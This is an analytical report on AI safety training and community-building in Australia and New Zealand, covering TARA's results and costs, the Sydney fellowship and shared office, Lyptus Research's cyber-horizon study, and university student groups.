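Fifteen of 19 is 79%, but when TARA recruited for 2026, it announced that 89% of the pilot's participants were more motivated. It did not explain the difference. The exact share is 78.9%, so somebody may have dropped a digit to get 89%, or 17 of the 19 may have given a positive answer when TARA asked again later. The 79% figure is safer because Castaing and Gardner-Challis published the count behind it.

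In the same announcement, TARA claimed that 94% of participants would recommend the course. This is almost certainly the average score of 9.43 out of 10 restated as a percentage of people, since 18 of 19 would round to 95%. TARA also described 45% of participants as full-time professionals, but no whole number of people gives that percentage in a group of either 19 or 21. These errors are small and don't change the picture of a popular course, but they matter for the employment figures, where TARA again published percentages first and a count only later.

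### Fellowships and jobs

Six months after the pilot, TARA reported that 29% of participants had gone on to further competitive fellowships, such as SPAR and LASR Labs, and that 29% had moved into AI safety roles. It did not give a denominator, but it cannot have been the 19 graduates, because five of 19 is 26% and six of 19 is 32%. A figure of 29% would match six of the 21 people who started, or five of 17 or four of 14 if some graduates did not reply. TARA also did not report how many people did both, so the share who did at least one could be anywhere from 29% to about 58%.

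In mid-2026 TARA reported that nine of its 15 tracked graduates from 2025 (60%) had secured a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year.

| Group | People | Share with a fellowship or role |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates TARA tracked | 15 | 60% |
| Everyone who finished | 19 | 47% |
| Everyone who started | 21 | 43% |

The two lower percentages count everyone TARA did not track as having found neither a fellowship nor a job. If all four untracked graduates had found one, the share of graduates with a fellowship or job would rise to 68%. But graduates with good news are easier to track, so the true share is probably closer to 47% than to 68%.

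Kyriacos's original target was for more than 50% of participants to move into AI safety roles within 12 months, not counting fellowships. Even among the 15 whom TARA tracked, eight of the nine successes would have to be jobs to meet that target. At six months, fellowships and jobs were equally common, so the course very probably fell short. The target was high for a Saturday course, given that even MATS, which takes people who are much further along, reports 75%.

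The combined figure also includes very different outcomes. SPAR is remote and part-time, while LASR Labs is a 13-week program in London with a stipend. The first roles that graduates found were also part-time. A place at LASR Labs may help someone's career more than a few paid hours a week, so there is a case for counting fellowships. But they should be listed separately, because a fellowship is still training, and a training course is meant to lead to something other than more training.

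Kyriacos also aimed for more than a quarter of the projects to be of publishable quality. At six months, TARA counted two published outputs from the project phase. This doesn't show whether the projects met the target, because publishable work may remain unpublished, but two is a modest number for 19 graduates.

Broeren's path shows how hard it is to say what the course contributed. After TARA he won a place on SPAR and then became TARA's technical programme manager, so he counts as a success on any of these tallies. But he had also been president and education director of the effective altruism group at the University of Melbourne from 2022 to 2024, and had helped to organise a conference. He might well have found work in the field anyway. TARA may have given him the technical skills to do a different job in the field, but a count of people in AI safety roles would not show that effect.

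### What a place cost

The pilot had a budget of A$22,856 and cost A$18,880, which is A$899 for each of the 21 participants, or A$994 for each of the 19 who finished.

Kyriacos drew up the budget in US dollars, which converts to round numbers at 65 US cents to the Australian dollar: 130 hours of teaching at A$70 an hour, a A$15 lunch for each person each Saturday, A$150 of computing credit per person, and A$400 a week for rooms. Bellroy in Melbourne and the Sydney Knowledge Hub provided the rooms free, which saved roughly A$5,200. The total underspend was only A$3,976, so the other items together ran about A$1,200 over budget, partly because the pilot was a week longer than he had planned.

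Castaing and Gardner-Challis estimate that each additional participant cost A$382, for things like lunch and computing. If that is right, about A$10,900 of the total did not depend on the number of participants. Most of this was the teacher's pay, which would come to A$9,800 for 14 weeks at the advertised rate and hours. Filling all 25 planned places would have lowered the average cost per participant to about A$816. The saving ends when the group needs a second teacher.

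These sums do not include pay for the people who ran the course. After a commenter on the pilot report wrote that the organisers had achieved an impressive amount on the budget, one organiser replied that he had changed the summary. It now states that the organisers were volunteers or were paid from other grants, and that the course would otherwise have cost much more. He still thought the model was five to 15 times cheaper than an in-person fellowship, and said the pilot might look more than 20 times cheaper because of the unpaid work. In a further comment, someone asked what the course would cost if the organisers' time were included.

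The reply allows a rough estimate of the true cost. If A$899 is one-twentieth of the cost of a fellowship place, the fellowship costs about A$18,000, and a course five to 15 times cheaper would cost between A$1,200 and A$3,600 per person. Estimating from the organisers' hours gives a similar figure. If two organisers each worked ten hours a week for the 21 weeks from the announcement to the final session, at the teacher's rate of A$70 an hour, their time would add A$29,400 and bring the cost to about A$2,300 per participant. With one organiser, it would be about A$1,600. The number of hours is a guess, but the pilot probably cost around twice the published figure.

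TARA still looks like good value. Even if only three of the nine graduates with fellowships or roles owed them to the course, each of those three would have cost about A$16,000 on the higher estimate, roughly half of the £15,000 stipend that LASR Labs pays each fellow. The comparison is loose because LASR Labs fellows produce research during their 13 weeks, while TARA participants are mostly still learning. Castaing and Gardner-Challis judged that the mixed model keeps at least 70% of the quality of a residential course, but they did not test this by giving TARA and ARENA graduates the same task.

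Budgets leave out the largest cost, the participants' own time. The fourteen Saturdays take 105 hours, worth A$7,350 at the teacher's rate, not counting evening study. Participants in 2025 evidently thought the course was worth that time, but a badly matched partner or a poor exercise costs more than the accounts show.

### From two cities to six, and beyond

Kyriacos first planned to start the course each February and recruit from AIS ANZ's careers conference the previous November. Since its split from AIS ANZ, TARA has planned two rounds a year, from March to June and from September to December. In *Getting into AI Safety*, TARA advises participants to expect two to seven hours of independent study a week on top of the Saturdays.

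For the first round of 2026, TARA aimed to run in Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Singapore, Manila, Taipei and Tokyo, depending on demand. Applications were due by 23 January. Some weeks later, TARA had accepted about 75 people in six cities and was looking for nine more by 1 March. All the planned cities except Taipei had places open, so the Taipei course almost certainly did not run. Three of the six cities were in Australia and none were in New Zealand.

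For the larger course, TARA planned to have three or four teachers, each working online with about 26 participants in two cities grouped by time zone. It wanted teachers who had completed most or all of the ARENA curriculum, so graduates of the pilot, which covered less than half of it, would have needed further study to qualify. For the second round it offered A$80 an hour for about 13 hours a week. Over 14 weeks that comes to A$14,560 per teacher, or A$560 for each of 26 participants, compared with about A$470 in the pilot. Growth therefore does not make the teaching cheaper per participant, but it does spread the cost of a director and a programme manager over more people.

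In mid-2026 TARA advertised its second round with 12 possible cities. The list included Taipei again, as well as Hong Kong, Bangalore, Delhi, Hyderabad and, for the first time, Auckland. TARA again waited to see applications before choosing the final cities, so none of the 12 was certain to host a course.

TARA has published few results from its expansion. Its round 2 advert reported a 90% likelihood of recommending the course, with 95% of participants very or extremely satisfied with its management and 91% of participants more likely to pursue a career in AI safety. If these figures cover both the pilot and the first round of 2026, ratings seem to have fallen slightly from the pilot's 94% and 100% as the course grew about fourfold. A small drop would be unsurprising with new cities and new teachers. TARA did not include a completion rate for the 2026 participants, and the figure of nine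 out of 15 covers only the 2025 group in Sydney and Melbourne. It also did not include results for each city, so the published figures don't show whether the model works as well in Manila.

Castaing and Gardner-Challis believed TARA could eventually train more than 1,000 people a year. Two rounds a year of 84 participants each would train 168. At 26 participants per teacher, training 1,000 would require about 38 teaching posts a year, each filled by someone who knows the ARENA material well and is free on Saturdays. TARA would also need far more applicants, and it was still filling places in late February 2026, a month after its original deadline.

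*Singapore Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (STARA)* is a funding request on Manifund for a separate course in Singapore that follows the same ARENA model. On that page, Leong repeated the warning Kidd had given about TARA's graduates.

The change is probably an improvement for Sydney and Melbourne, where people can now take the course twice a year instead of once. Brisbane, which was in the original plan but not the pilot, now has a group too. Participants still meet in person with people from their own city, so they form the same local connections as before. They may find it harder to stay connected afterwards. In 2025 the network that ran the course also ran the monthly meetups, so graduates could go to the next one and see the same organisers. Now two organisations have to coordinate this follow-up, and the pilot's organisers already thought they had done too little of it.

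Kyriacos's first aim was to enlarge the AI safety community in Australia and New Zealand, and he hoped TARA's graduates would staff an Australian institute that did not yet exist. Only four of the 12 cities on the round 2 list are in these two countries, so TARA's success rates will reflect results there less and less unless it reports them by city.

Smaller cities have gained least from TARA. In his proposal, Kyriacos imagined satellite groups in places like Adelaide, Perth, Wellington or Auckland, where as few as two exceptional applicants would meet in person and join a larger group online. In 2026, TARA required participants to live in one of its cities and attend in person. It has looked for new participants in Delhi and Tokyo, which have many more programmers, but a software engineer in Perth still has to move to take part.

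## Sydney: a summer fellowship and a shared office

In the two months before TARA's first round of 2026, a smaller group met in Sydney for the Sydney AI Safety Fellowship. The fellowship is for people who already know the basics and want to decide which problems in AI safety to work on, and it has no coding syllabus. The fellows met at the Sydney AI Safety Space (SASS), a shared office that opened in early 2025 under another name and now has about 20 members.

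### A summer to decide what to work on

The organisers planned a ten-week fellowship for 2026, with seven weeks partly in person between 10 January and 1 March. Fellows first met on a call and worked on their project ideas, then met in person for an opening weekend. After that they had to attend every Saturday from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. and could also come in on one weekday. In the last three weeks the organisers helped them remotely to finish their projects and plan what to do next.

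A typical Saturday had half an hour of preparation, a two-hour discussion, an hour with a speaker, lunch, half an hour with a mentor and three hours of project work. With reading and the optional day, the weekly commitment was 13 to 18 hours, including five to ten for the project. Over seven weeks, that allows 35 to 70 hours on a project, compared with the 22.5 hours of class time that TARA's participants had for theirs.

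Chris Leong, the co-founder of AIS ANZ, ran the Sydney AI Safety Fellowship with Jack Payne, a machine-learning engineer who had completed TARA. When the organisers announced it, they described most programmes in the field as ways to speed up a career. They expected theirs to improve people's chances of getting into AI safety too, but called that aim "merely secondary". They promised to do their best to equip fellows to make a difference, despite extreme uncertainty about how AI will develop.

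The six weekly discussions had no fixed curriculum, and the organisers chose the content to suit the participants. According to the Sydney AI Safety Fellowship's website, much of the time would be spent on the different ways people have tried to reason about AI systems that nobody has built yet. The organisers discouraged applications from people who found such discussions frustrating, thought predicting technology was pointless, wanted to spend all their time coding, or lost interest during technical conversations.

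Applicants needed to know some machine learning, such as the difference between training and test data, and some of the field's standard arguments. One is instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as resources and protection from being switched off. Applicants therefore needed much of what an introductory course teaches, but not the engineering that TARA teaches. The fellowship also welcomed people interested in governance or in starting organisations.

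The case for putting judgement first is that someone can become very good at one kind of experiment and then spend years on a question that doesn't matter. A young field has few senior people to warn newcomers about this, and Sydney has fewer than London. The same shortage limits the fellowship, because people usually improve their judgement by having someone more experienced criticise their plans, and half an hour a week with a mentor leaves little time for that. The speakers made up for some of this. The organisers said they chose speakers for what fellows could learn from them rather than for their status, and kept the talks short to leave time for questions.

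It is also much harder to tell whether the fellowship works. A teacher can check whether a TARA participant's code runs, but there is no similar check for whether a fellow better understands which risks deserve attention. A fellow who decides after seven weeks to stay in medicine or go into biosecurity may have made a good decision, but would count as a failure if success were measured by AI safety jobs.

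Fellows received free lunches, a desk two days a week, computing for experiments and a few social events, but no stipend or accommodation. The organisers said they might refund flights for the strongest candidates, up to the cost of a trip from elsewhere in Australia or New Zealand. Only the Saturdays were compulsory, so someone living in Sydney could keep a job. The arrangement favoured Sydney residents and people with savings, because a fellow from Christchurch, for example, would have had to pay seven weeks' rent in one of the region's most expensive cities.

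### Five fellows in the first round

The 2026 fellowship was the third. Leong ran the first in person in the summer of 2021–22, at the height of Australia's Omicron wave, and spent the opening weeks in isolation. He organised it late and accepted everyone who applied. Only one fellow had a research project. The others used the time to work out whether to move their careers or planned doctorates towards AI safety, which is close to the programme's stated purpose in 2026.

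That round had five fellows. In late 2025 the organisers reported that three were working in AI safety and that a fourth had co-founded an organisation working on existential risk, which still exists, though he has moved on. Three of five is 60%, but one person changing jobs would move the figure by 20 points. The fellows also had almost four years to find those jobs, far longer than TARA's graduates had.

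The organisers judged the second round, which was online, "much less effective". They said that "several" participants now work professionally in AI safety, but did not give the size of the group. They added that none of these outcomes measures counterfactual impact and that the field has become more competitive. At least two of the first five had just finished honours degrees and were about to start doctorates. Leong thought at the time that the fellowship had mattered most to two people who were interested in AI safety but had not yet done much about it.

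The organisers do not appear to have published the number of fellows in 2026. They wanted to run a Melbourne group under Michael Kerrison if they received enough strong applications. Kerrison became director of AIS ANZ soon afterwards. In their announcement, the organisers called the Melbourne group "likely" but warned that the tailored discussions might be available only in Sydney. The Sydney group met at SASS, but there is no published sign that the Melbourne group did.

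### From the Knowledge Hub to Chippendale

The shared office began as the Sydney AI Safety Hub (SASH), a project of AIS ANZ. Yanni Kyriacos, then the network's director, arranged for it to start in March 2025 with eight desks inside the Sydney Knowledge Hub, a University of Sydney centre that helps researchers turn their work into businesses. The Knowledge Hub offered to convert an empty space into an office, pay half the running costs and leave membership decisions to SASH.

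Kyriacos planned to begin with five organisations, all of which had confirmed interest, and to admit independent researchers, postgraduates and returning expatriates from the third month. Two of the five, the Gradient Institute and an AI safety company called Harmony Intelligence, already had offices in the Knowledge Hub. Their staff could already meet in the kitchen, so SASH would have added most for people without an office.

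His targets for the first year included at least 30 different members, an average of four to six people a day using the eight desks (50 to 75% occupancy), and at least five collaborative projects or job changes that would not have happened otherwise.

The first grant paid for only March and April. The office continued as SASS, with Hunter Jay and Zac Broeren as volunteer directors, and is now in a building called Broad Church in Chippendale, an inner suburb beside the university. Broeren is the TARA graduate who became that course's technical programme manager. Jay is an entrepreneur who sold a robotics startup to a European buyer. In Capital Brief's *'Everyone dies, or worse'*, he put the chance that AI goes "quite badly", meaning human extinction or worse, at 20 to 30%. Kyriacos stopped running the office but still works there.

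In a mid-2026 funding request, the Sydney AI Safety Space's directors reported 17 members in April 2026, up from 10 in June 2025. Their budget for the following year assumes more than 20 members and an average of eight occupied desks. That works out to about two days a week per member, so the space must be a second workplace for many of them. The directors began tracking desk use in detail only in the second quarter of 2026, so the growth reported for the first year is in membership, not desk use.

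Members include staff of the Australian AISI, Harmony Intelligence, TARA and FAR.AI, a research organisation based in Berkeley. Several researchers from MATS also work there, as do university students and a few current and former engineers from the software company Atlassian who want to move into AI safety. The mix of members is probably more useful than their number, because a student can have lunch with someone who tests models for the government and someone who does the same job from Chippendale for an American employer.

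The office also hosts events. Stephen Elliott, a member, ran the Sydney edition of a hackathon on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their users. Brayden McLean of Anthropic came for a question-and-answer session, and researchers visiting for the July AI Safety Forum at the University of Sydney worked from the office. The forum had government sponsorship, according to Gradient Institute's *Australian AI Safety Forum 2026*.

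### How a shared office is supposed to produce research

Jay's explanation is mostly about unplanned interactions. Independent researchers tend to work alone, often at home, and get feedback only when they publish. In an office they can show a half-finished result to someone at the next desk. Some discover that their skills fit together and start a project, and the rest get introductions to mentors and funders who would otherwise be hard to reach from Sydney. Jay also thinks people work harder around others who care about the same problem.

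Whether this happens depends on how many members there are and how often they come in. Ten members can form 45 pairs and 17 can form 136, so the possible partnerships roughly tripled while membership grew by 70%. But two people also have to be in the office at the same time. If each member came in on two random days out of five, any two would overlap about one working day in six, which is enough to become friendly within a couple of months. With half as many members coming half as often, it would hardly work. This is presumably why the directors worry about losing what they call critical mass.

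Ryan Kidd of MATS cited two precedents when he agreed to pay for SASH's first two months. METR grew up in Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley, and Apollo Research began in MATS's London office, which became the London Initiative for Safe AI. Both are impressive, but Kidd chose them from offices in the two cities where the most AI safety researchers already lived, and some of those people would have found each other anyway. A fair test would also count the offices that produced nothing, which funding requests leave out.

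### Lyptus Research

The best example from SASS is Lyptus Research, a group of three that published its first major study in April 2026. Its founder, Sean Peters, had spent 12 years as a software engineer and team lead on research projects ranging from radio astronomy to cultivated meat. The other two members are Payne, who helped run the fellowship, and Slava Chalnev, a MATS alumnus who works on interpretability.

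The study estimates how quickly AI systems are improving at hacking. Its method comes from METR and has four steps:

1. Estimate how long each task would take a human professional.
2. Let each model attempt the tasks, and record which ones it completes.
3. Fit a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer.
4. Find the task length at which that chance is 50%. This is the model's time horizon.

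A three-hour horizon means the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take an expert three hours. The model itself may finish much sooner.

Peters had done a first version alone. In June 2025 he found a horizon of six minutes for the best models and a doubling time of about five months (Peters, 2025, *Extending cyber task horizons*). He acknowledged that each model had only one attempt at each task, that he had relied heavily on AI to estimate human times, and that all the longer tasks came from hacking competitions. By November he and Payne, who led the new work, were adding tasks based on real software flaws, repeating the runs and looking for a security professional to estimate the times.

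The version Lyptus published used 291 tasks and ten security professionals. According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 452*, the horizon doubled every 9.8 months across models released since 2019, and every 5.7 months across those released since 2024. The best two models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours. The best model with freely downloadable weights was 5.7 months behind them.

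Six minutes to 3.2 hours is five doublings, which should take more than two years at the study's own rate, but the two sets of models were only about eight months apart. The new tasks, better time estimates and repeated runs must therefore have raised the figures for older models as well, so the two studies do not form a single trend.

The new figures also depend on how many tokens, or short pieces of text, the researchers allowed a model per attempt. The main results used a limit of two million. With ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The study's trend would predict a gain that large from ten months of new models. Britain's AISI has since made its own estimates for hacking tasks and found a faster rate. Its doubling time for the period before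 Anthropic's Mythos was between 4.1 and 5 months, whichever single model it left out.

The study attracted more attention than a first publication from a tiny group usually does. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opened an issue of his newsletter with it. Joel Becker, who works at METR and had awarded Peters his first two grants, called him one of the most competent people building on METR's work. Becker also thought the study compared well with the British institute's equivalent. The grants are a reason to discount his praise a little, but he also knows the method better than almost anyone.

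Becker's main criticism was that the newest models would probably complete nearly all of the 291 tasks, so the test could no longer measure how much they had improved. Peters largely agreed, at least for models with larger token budgets. He added that breaking into a company while its staff defend it is very different from solving an isolated task, and proposed to study that next.

### What the office contributed

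Jay wrote that Peters, Payne and Chalnev had all worked independently at SASS before Lyptus existed, and he claimed only "some credit" for SASS in bringing them together. He is also on Lyptus's board, so he knows the history well, but his ties to both organisations give him reason to tell it favourably.

Lyptus Research's own accounts do not mention the office. In its report on one of its early grants, Lyptus credits the two grants with funding Peters's career change and leading to the group's formation. Peters was writing for his funders, so the omission is weak evidence that the office did not matter. Still, the grants paid for salaries, computing and the ten professionals' time, which desk space in Chippendale could not have replaced.

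Judging by the dates, the office seems to have mattered more for the team than for the idea. By early July 2025, when SASS had about ten members, Peters had already chosen the question, adapted the method and published a result. With the later grants, he could probably have produced an improved version anywhere.

It is less clear that he would have done it with Payne. By late 2025 Payne had been part of the AIS ANZ community for 18 months and had been through TARA, so the two could have met at a monthly meetup in Sydney. Chalnev's involvement is the strongest evidence that the office mattered, because interpretability has little to do with timing hackers, and people with such different interests are less likely to join the same organisation unless they already know each other. Even so, Sydney's AI safety scene is small, and three people working in it full-time would probably have met anyway.

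It would help to ask the three how they met and whether they would have teamed up in 2025 without the Sydney office. Their answer to the second question would still be a guess, and people tend to remember a successful partnership as either inevitable or lucky.

Lyptus is also the only clear case of its kind. Jay lists TARA and the fellowship among the things SASS has supported, but both are older than the office. Kyriacos had hoped for five collaborations or job changes in the first year that would not otherwise have happened. Lyptus may account for one, or up to three if each staff member counts separately. SASS has not published a count.

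### Six weeks at A$1,000

SASS's directors have proposed offering small grants as well as desks. Up to 12 people a year would each receive A$1,000 a week for six weeks to start an AI safety project. The weekly payment is roughly the full-time minimum wage in Australia, or about 14 hours' pay at the rate TARA paid its first teacher. It would be too little for an Atlassian engineer who needs to match a salary, but it could cover the rent for someone between jobs who wants to test an idea.

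Jay reasons that people at the SASS office learn about projects earlier than funders do. A funder usually has to judge a written application from a stranger, while people at SASS would have sat near the applicant for weeks and would know whether that person finishes projects. SASS could decide quickly, without much paperwork, and the money might lead someone to start full-time work sooner, or to start when they otherwise wouldn't. Jay also expects the grants to make the office easier to find and more attractive to capable people. BlueDot Impact already has a similar rapid grants scheme.

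He named three people who might have received one in the past year:

- **Sean Peters**, for his change of career and the early work on hacking.
- **Slava Chalnev**, for work on activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe in words what another model's internal activity represents. Nobody has a list of correct descriptions to train them on. Chalnev explored a way round this called cycle consistency, which generally means converting an output back into the original form and checking that the two match. Anthropic later referred to the work, according to Jay.
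- **Stephen Elliott**, for his work on systems made up of several AI agents.

These are good projects, but all three went ahead without the grant, so they are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Peters finished his first study on his own and had a much larger grant by September 2025. At best, A$6,000 would have made a few months easier for him. A grant would make the most difference to people who otherwise give up an idea and go back to their old job, but they are hard to identify afterwards. Jay says he noticed several cases where a small grant would have helped, and it would be useful to know in how many of them the person gave up and went back.

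Judging people by working beside them also has drawbacks. The directors would be choosing among colleagues and friends, and it is hard to turn down someone who shares your office. People who are quiet or can only come in on Fridays may look less promising than they are. Asking one person outside Sydney to read each proposal would help and would hardly slow things down.

### Two ways the directors think it could fail

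Jay named two opposite ways the office might fail. The first is that the community shrinks or its members leave for other hubs, mainly San Francisco. Fewer people would use the desks, and those who remained would have less reason to come in. Jay thinks this is less likely than it was a year earlier because membership has grown. But the office is still vulnerable to losing a few regulars. If Lyptus's three staff came in every day, they would fill three of the eight desks the budget expects to be in use.

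The second is growing too quickly or too broadly. Most members are very technical, and many expect AI to match or exceed human abilities across the board, perhaps soon. One of SASS's aims is to bring in people who are new to these ideas. But Jay fears that as AI becomes mainstream, the conversation could become shallower until the most knowledgeable members stop coming and others follow. He doesn't consider this a major risk yet.

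A cautious admissions policy guards against the second failure but makes the first more likely. It also has a drawback that Jay does not discuss. An office where most people expect very powerful AI soon helps members do work based on that assumption, but makes them less likely to find out if it is wrong. Staff from the Australian AISI may be the most useful members in this respect, because their institute also has to deal with scams and discrimination.

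A third weakness of the arrangement is that the two volunteers who run the office both have other responsibilities. The directors' larger budget includes a part-time manager, who would take over some of Jay's unpaid work.

### Was there enough talent in Sydney?

When Kidd funded the first office over the summer of 2024–25, he considered Australia's talent base quite strong but wrote that Sydney might not have enough strong people or new organisations to justify an office of that size. Most comparable offices were close to leading universities, but he noted that the University of Sydney ranked 69th in the world for computer science, and he knew of no dedicated AI safety group there. Canberra and Melbourne were possible alternatives because the philosopher Seth Lazar and the mathematician Dan Murfet had research groups there. He funded the Sydney office anyway, partly because two months cost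 so little, and encouraged Kyriacos to help new organisations get started.

SASS has answered the question about size. It expects to fill an average of eight desks, more than Kyriacos aimed for, and it has produced at least one new organisation, whose staff share Kidd's good opinion of Australian talent. In Lyptus Research's funding request, *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*, Peters and his colleagues argued that nonprofits in San Francisco and London reportedly lack talented people, while Australia has the people but lacks institutions for them to work in. Lyptus has an interest in this argument because it hopes to become one of those institutions, but its own staff are evidence for it, since all three were living in Australia and able to do well-regarded work once somebody paid them.

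The university seems to have mattered less than Kidd expected. Apart from the students, the members SASS lists come from software companies, overseas programmes, small nonprofits and the government. Kidd seems to have been most right about the city's corporate technology scene, which he had mentioned as a source of talent. SASS reports nothing to suggest that the university now has the research group he found missing, and the office has moved out of the university's premises. The office's success does not show that Sydney was a better choice than Melbourne or Canberra, since nobody opened the same office in those cities.

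The depth of talent is harder to judge than the number of people, and one team of three is too little evidence. Peters told Becker that Lyptus lacked deep expertise in hacking and that a larger grant would let it hire a senior researcher in the field. Finding a strong candidate who lives in Sydney or will move there would be better evidence of depth than any membership figure.

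## University student groups

The Sydney office mostly serves people who have already decided to work on AI safety. University student groups reach people earlier, and many who turn up have never heard the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. The groups cost very little to run, since they need only a few keen students, a borrowed room and some food. They also depend heavily on whoever is leading them that year.

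*AI Safety University Organizing*, a guide based on talks with organisers of more than ten leading groups, puts the number of university AI safety groups worldwide at about 70, up from nearly zero a few years earlier. Many grew out of effective altruism groups and have since become more independent. The two best-documented groups in Australia and New Zealand, at the University of Queensland and the University of Canterbury, are still part of effective altruism groups.

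### What a group does in a semester

Organisers recruit in the first weeks of teaching, when students are choosing clubs. A new group has no mailing list, so it usually asks a larger society, such as the computing club, to advertise for it. It may also invite a speaker whose talk also advertises the course.

The main activity is a weekly reading course of seven or eight weeks, which fits between the start of semester and exams. Organisers almost always use an existing curriculum, often BlueDot's, and lead the discussion themselves. *AI safety university groups*, an early argument for such groups, held that a reading course based on an existing curriculum could attract dozens of students, including many whom a general effective altruism group would never reach. Students without the time or experience to run a course could advertise someone else's online course.

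The last session is typically about careers, and organisers use it to point people to programmes elsewhere. Students in Brisbane can now go on to TARA without moving, but those in Christchurch would still have to move.

### Two hours and dinner in Brisbane

The Queensland AI Safety Initiative (QuASI) is a student-led group at the University of Queensland. Its stated mission is to give students the knowledge and connections to engage with AI safety and governance, through discussions, fellowships and research. Its two fellowships, one technical and one on policy, are structured reading groups.

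QuASI's *Reading Fellowships* describes a technical course in which participants meet on campus for two hours a week for eight weeks. They read research papers in silence for the first hour, and members with AI safety research experience lead a discussion of the papers in the second. Topics include deceptive alignment (when a system only appears to share its developers' aims), failures of reinforcement learning, and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). QuASI provides dinner and asks for no preparation.

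The silent hour helps with a common problem in reading groups, that half the group has not done the reading. It also lets students with part-time jobs take part without losing another evening. The format limits depth, because eight weeks at two hours a week gives only 16 hours, half of it spent reading, and an hour is not long for a technical paper.

QuASI welcomes people from any discipline but aims its technical course at machine-learning researchers, science and engineering students and, unusually for a student club, people who manage or support AI safety research.

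QuASI mentions research initiatives but does not describe any, and it does not appear to have published a list of projects or the number of people who have taken its fellowships.

*Volunteer stipend for EA Brisbane and EA University of Queensland*, a funding request on Manifund, lists AI safety as one of the parent group's three streams at the university, beside animal advocacy and building the effective altruism community. The request was for a stipend so that two lead organisers could do less paid work. A group that shares its leaders with two other causes can lose momentum even if nobody decides to close it.

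### Reading courses at Canterbury

Ruben Castaing, who later helped run TARA's pilot, led an alignment course at the University of Canterbury in Christchurch in 2024, while he was a master's student in data science. It began in the week of 11 March and ran for seven weeks, with a bonus week on governance. The course used a curriculum originally designed by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. It started with an introduction to machine learning, so applicants needed no background in the subject.

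Each week, participants met for an hour and spent another 1.5 to 4 hours on reading and exercises, for a total of 17.5 to 35 hours over seven weeks. Even the minimum was slightly longer than QuASI's course. The organisers set the time and place after people had applied, so that they could fit everyone's timetable.

They recruited partly through a guest talk aimed at prospective applicants, Effective Altruism NZ's *Intro to AI Safety with Zoe Williams*, apparently held in the same month. Williams was acting co-director of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The number of people who applied or finished is not public.

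A later course in Christchurch is better documented because its organiser wrote an account of it for other students. It ran in person for eight weeks on BlueDot's materials and drew around nine people each week, mostly computer science students. The organiser was surprised by how willingly others helped. The computer science society advertised the course to most of the cohort, the effective altruism group paid for some of it, and AIS ANZ gave advice on marketing.

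Advertising through the computer science society brought in many students who were interested in AI but did not know why anyone worried about its safety. BlueDot's readings cover that question only briefly, probably because people who find BlueDot on their own are already convinced. The organiser planned to devote the first week of the next course to that question.

Some students' favourite session was a video in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy codes a small language model from scratch. That makes sense for programmers, but the video teaches how language models work and very little about making them safe. An organiser who ran only the sessions these students liked best would mostly be teaching machine learning, not AI safety.

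People also stayed within their groups of friends, which made them less willing to voice views they were unsure of. The organiser thought it would have helped to hold a pizza night at the start and to say early on that it was fine to be wrong. TARA's organisers had avoided much of this by changing the pairs every week.

In 2026 the university's effective altruism group tried a shorter format. In *EACU x CompSoc AI Safety Hackathon*, its president, Josh Hogarty, invited students to spend Saturday 15 August in a campus computer lab, working with neural networks and reinforcement learning. The computer society was a partner, lunch was free, and participants needed only some Python. Six hours of coding is a much smaller commitment than eight weeks of discussion and suits the students who liked Karpathy's video, but it leaves less time for the arguments about risk.

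### Seventeen hours per participant

The organiser of the eight-week course estimated the work at about 150 hours, or just under 17 hours per person based on the usual weekly attendance of nine. The figure per person may be a little lower, because more than nine different people may have come at some point.

Seventeen hours of labour per participant is a lot for a discussion course. TARA paid its first teacher for about 140 hours. If one organiser also spent ten hours a week on the pilot for the 21 weeks from its announcement to its final session (a guess, as before), that adds 210 hours. The total of 350 hours is also about 17 for each of the 21 participants, but they got 14 full Saturdays. Student courses save money because nobody is paid, but they take a lot of labour for very few people.

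Some of the work does not need repeating. The organiser adapted BlueDot's guides into slides, worked out whom to ask for help, and learned how to lead a discussion. If this preparation took two-thirds of the 150 hours, a second course for nine people would take 50 hours, or under six per participant, and the two courses together would average 11 hours per participant. If the organiser graduates without passing anything on, the next organiser would again spend about 17 hours per participant.

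An Australian bachelor's degree usually takes three years, so a student who starts organising in second year has perhaps three or four semesters left. A master's student may have only two. Within about a year of leading the 2024 course, Castaing was helping to run TARA in Sydney and Melbourne.

Organisers at Canterbury may have done the same preparation twice. The 2024 course and the later one covered many of the same topics, including interpretability, human feedback and governance. The later organiser wished that slides had existed at the start and did not mention the earlier course. Perhaps the two organisers knew each other but had nothing written to hand over. The later organiser has since published the slides and recruited a co-facilitator for the following semester, which should help the course continue after the organiser leaves.

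Besides slides, a successor needs a room, a budget and a contact at the computer society. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, an account of a group at the University of British Columbia in Canada, describes constant trouble finding venues after the founders decided that becoming an official club involved too much paperwork. The founders came to regret that decision, and they advise planning for succession early.

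In July 2025 Kairos, an overseas organisation that supports student AI safety groups, took over the funding of student organisers from Open Philanthropy, the American funder now called Coefficient Giving. Its remote Pathfinder Fellowship combines funding with mentoring. There is no public sign that anyone in Australia or New Zealand has received the fellowship. Kyriacos's 2025 funding plan for AIS ANZ contained no programme for campus groups, so the marketing advice to Christchurch seems to have been informal.

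### Which groups are active in 2026

The fullest list of groups is Alignment Ecosystem Development's *In-person AI safety communities*, which volunteers maintain. In May 2026 it listed only two student groups in the region, QuASI and Responsible AI Development (RAID) at the University of Melbourne, and marked both as active.

The ratings may be unreliable, because the same list placed the Sydney AI Safety Space at the University of Sydney, although the office has moved to Chippendale, and left out Canterbury's student group. It also rated Auckland's city group inactive, but AI Safety Auckland advertises a monthly hour-long discussion open to anyone.

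| University | Student group | Main subject | Latest datable sign of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queensland | QuASI | AI safety | Rated active, May 2026 |
| Canterbury | Effective Altruism Christchurch Universities | Effective altruism, with AI safety events | Hackathon announced for August 2026 |
| Melbourne | RAID | Responsible AI development | Careers event, early 2026 |
| Victoria (Wellington) | VicAI | AI in general | None |
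| Sydney | Sydney University Artificial Intelligence Association | AI in general | None |
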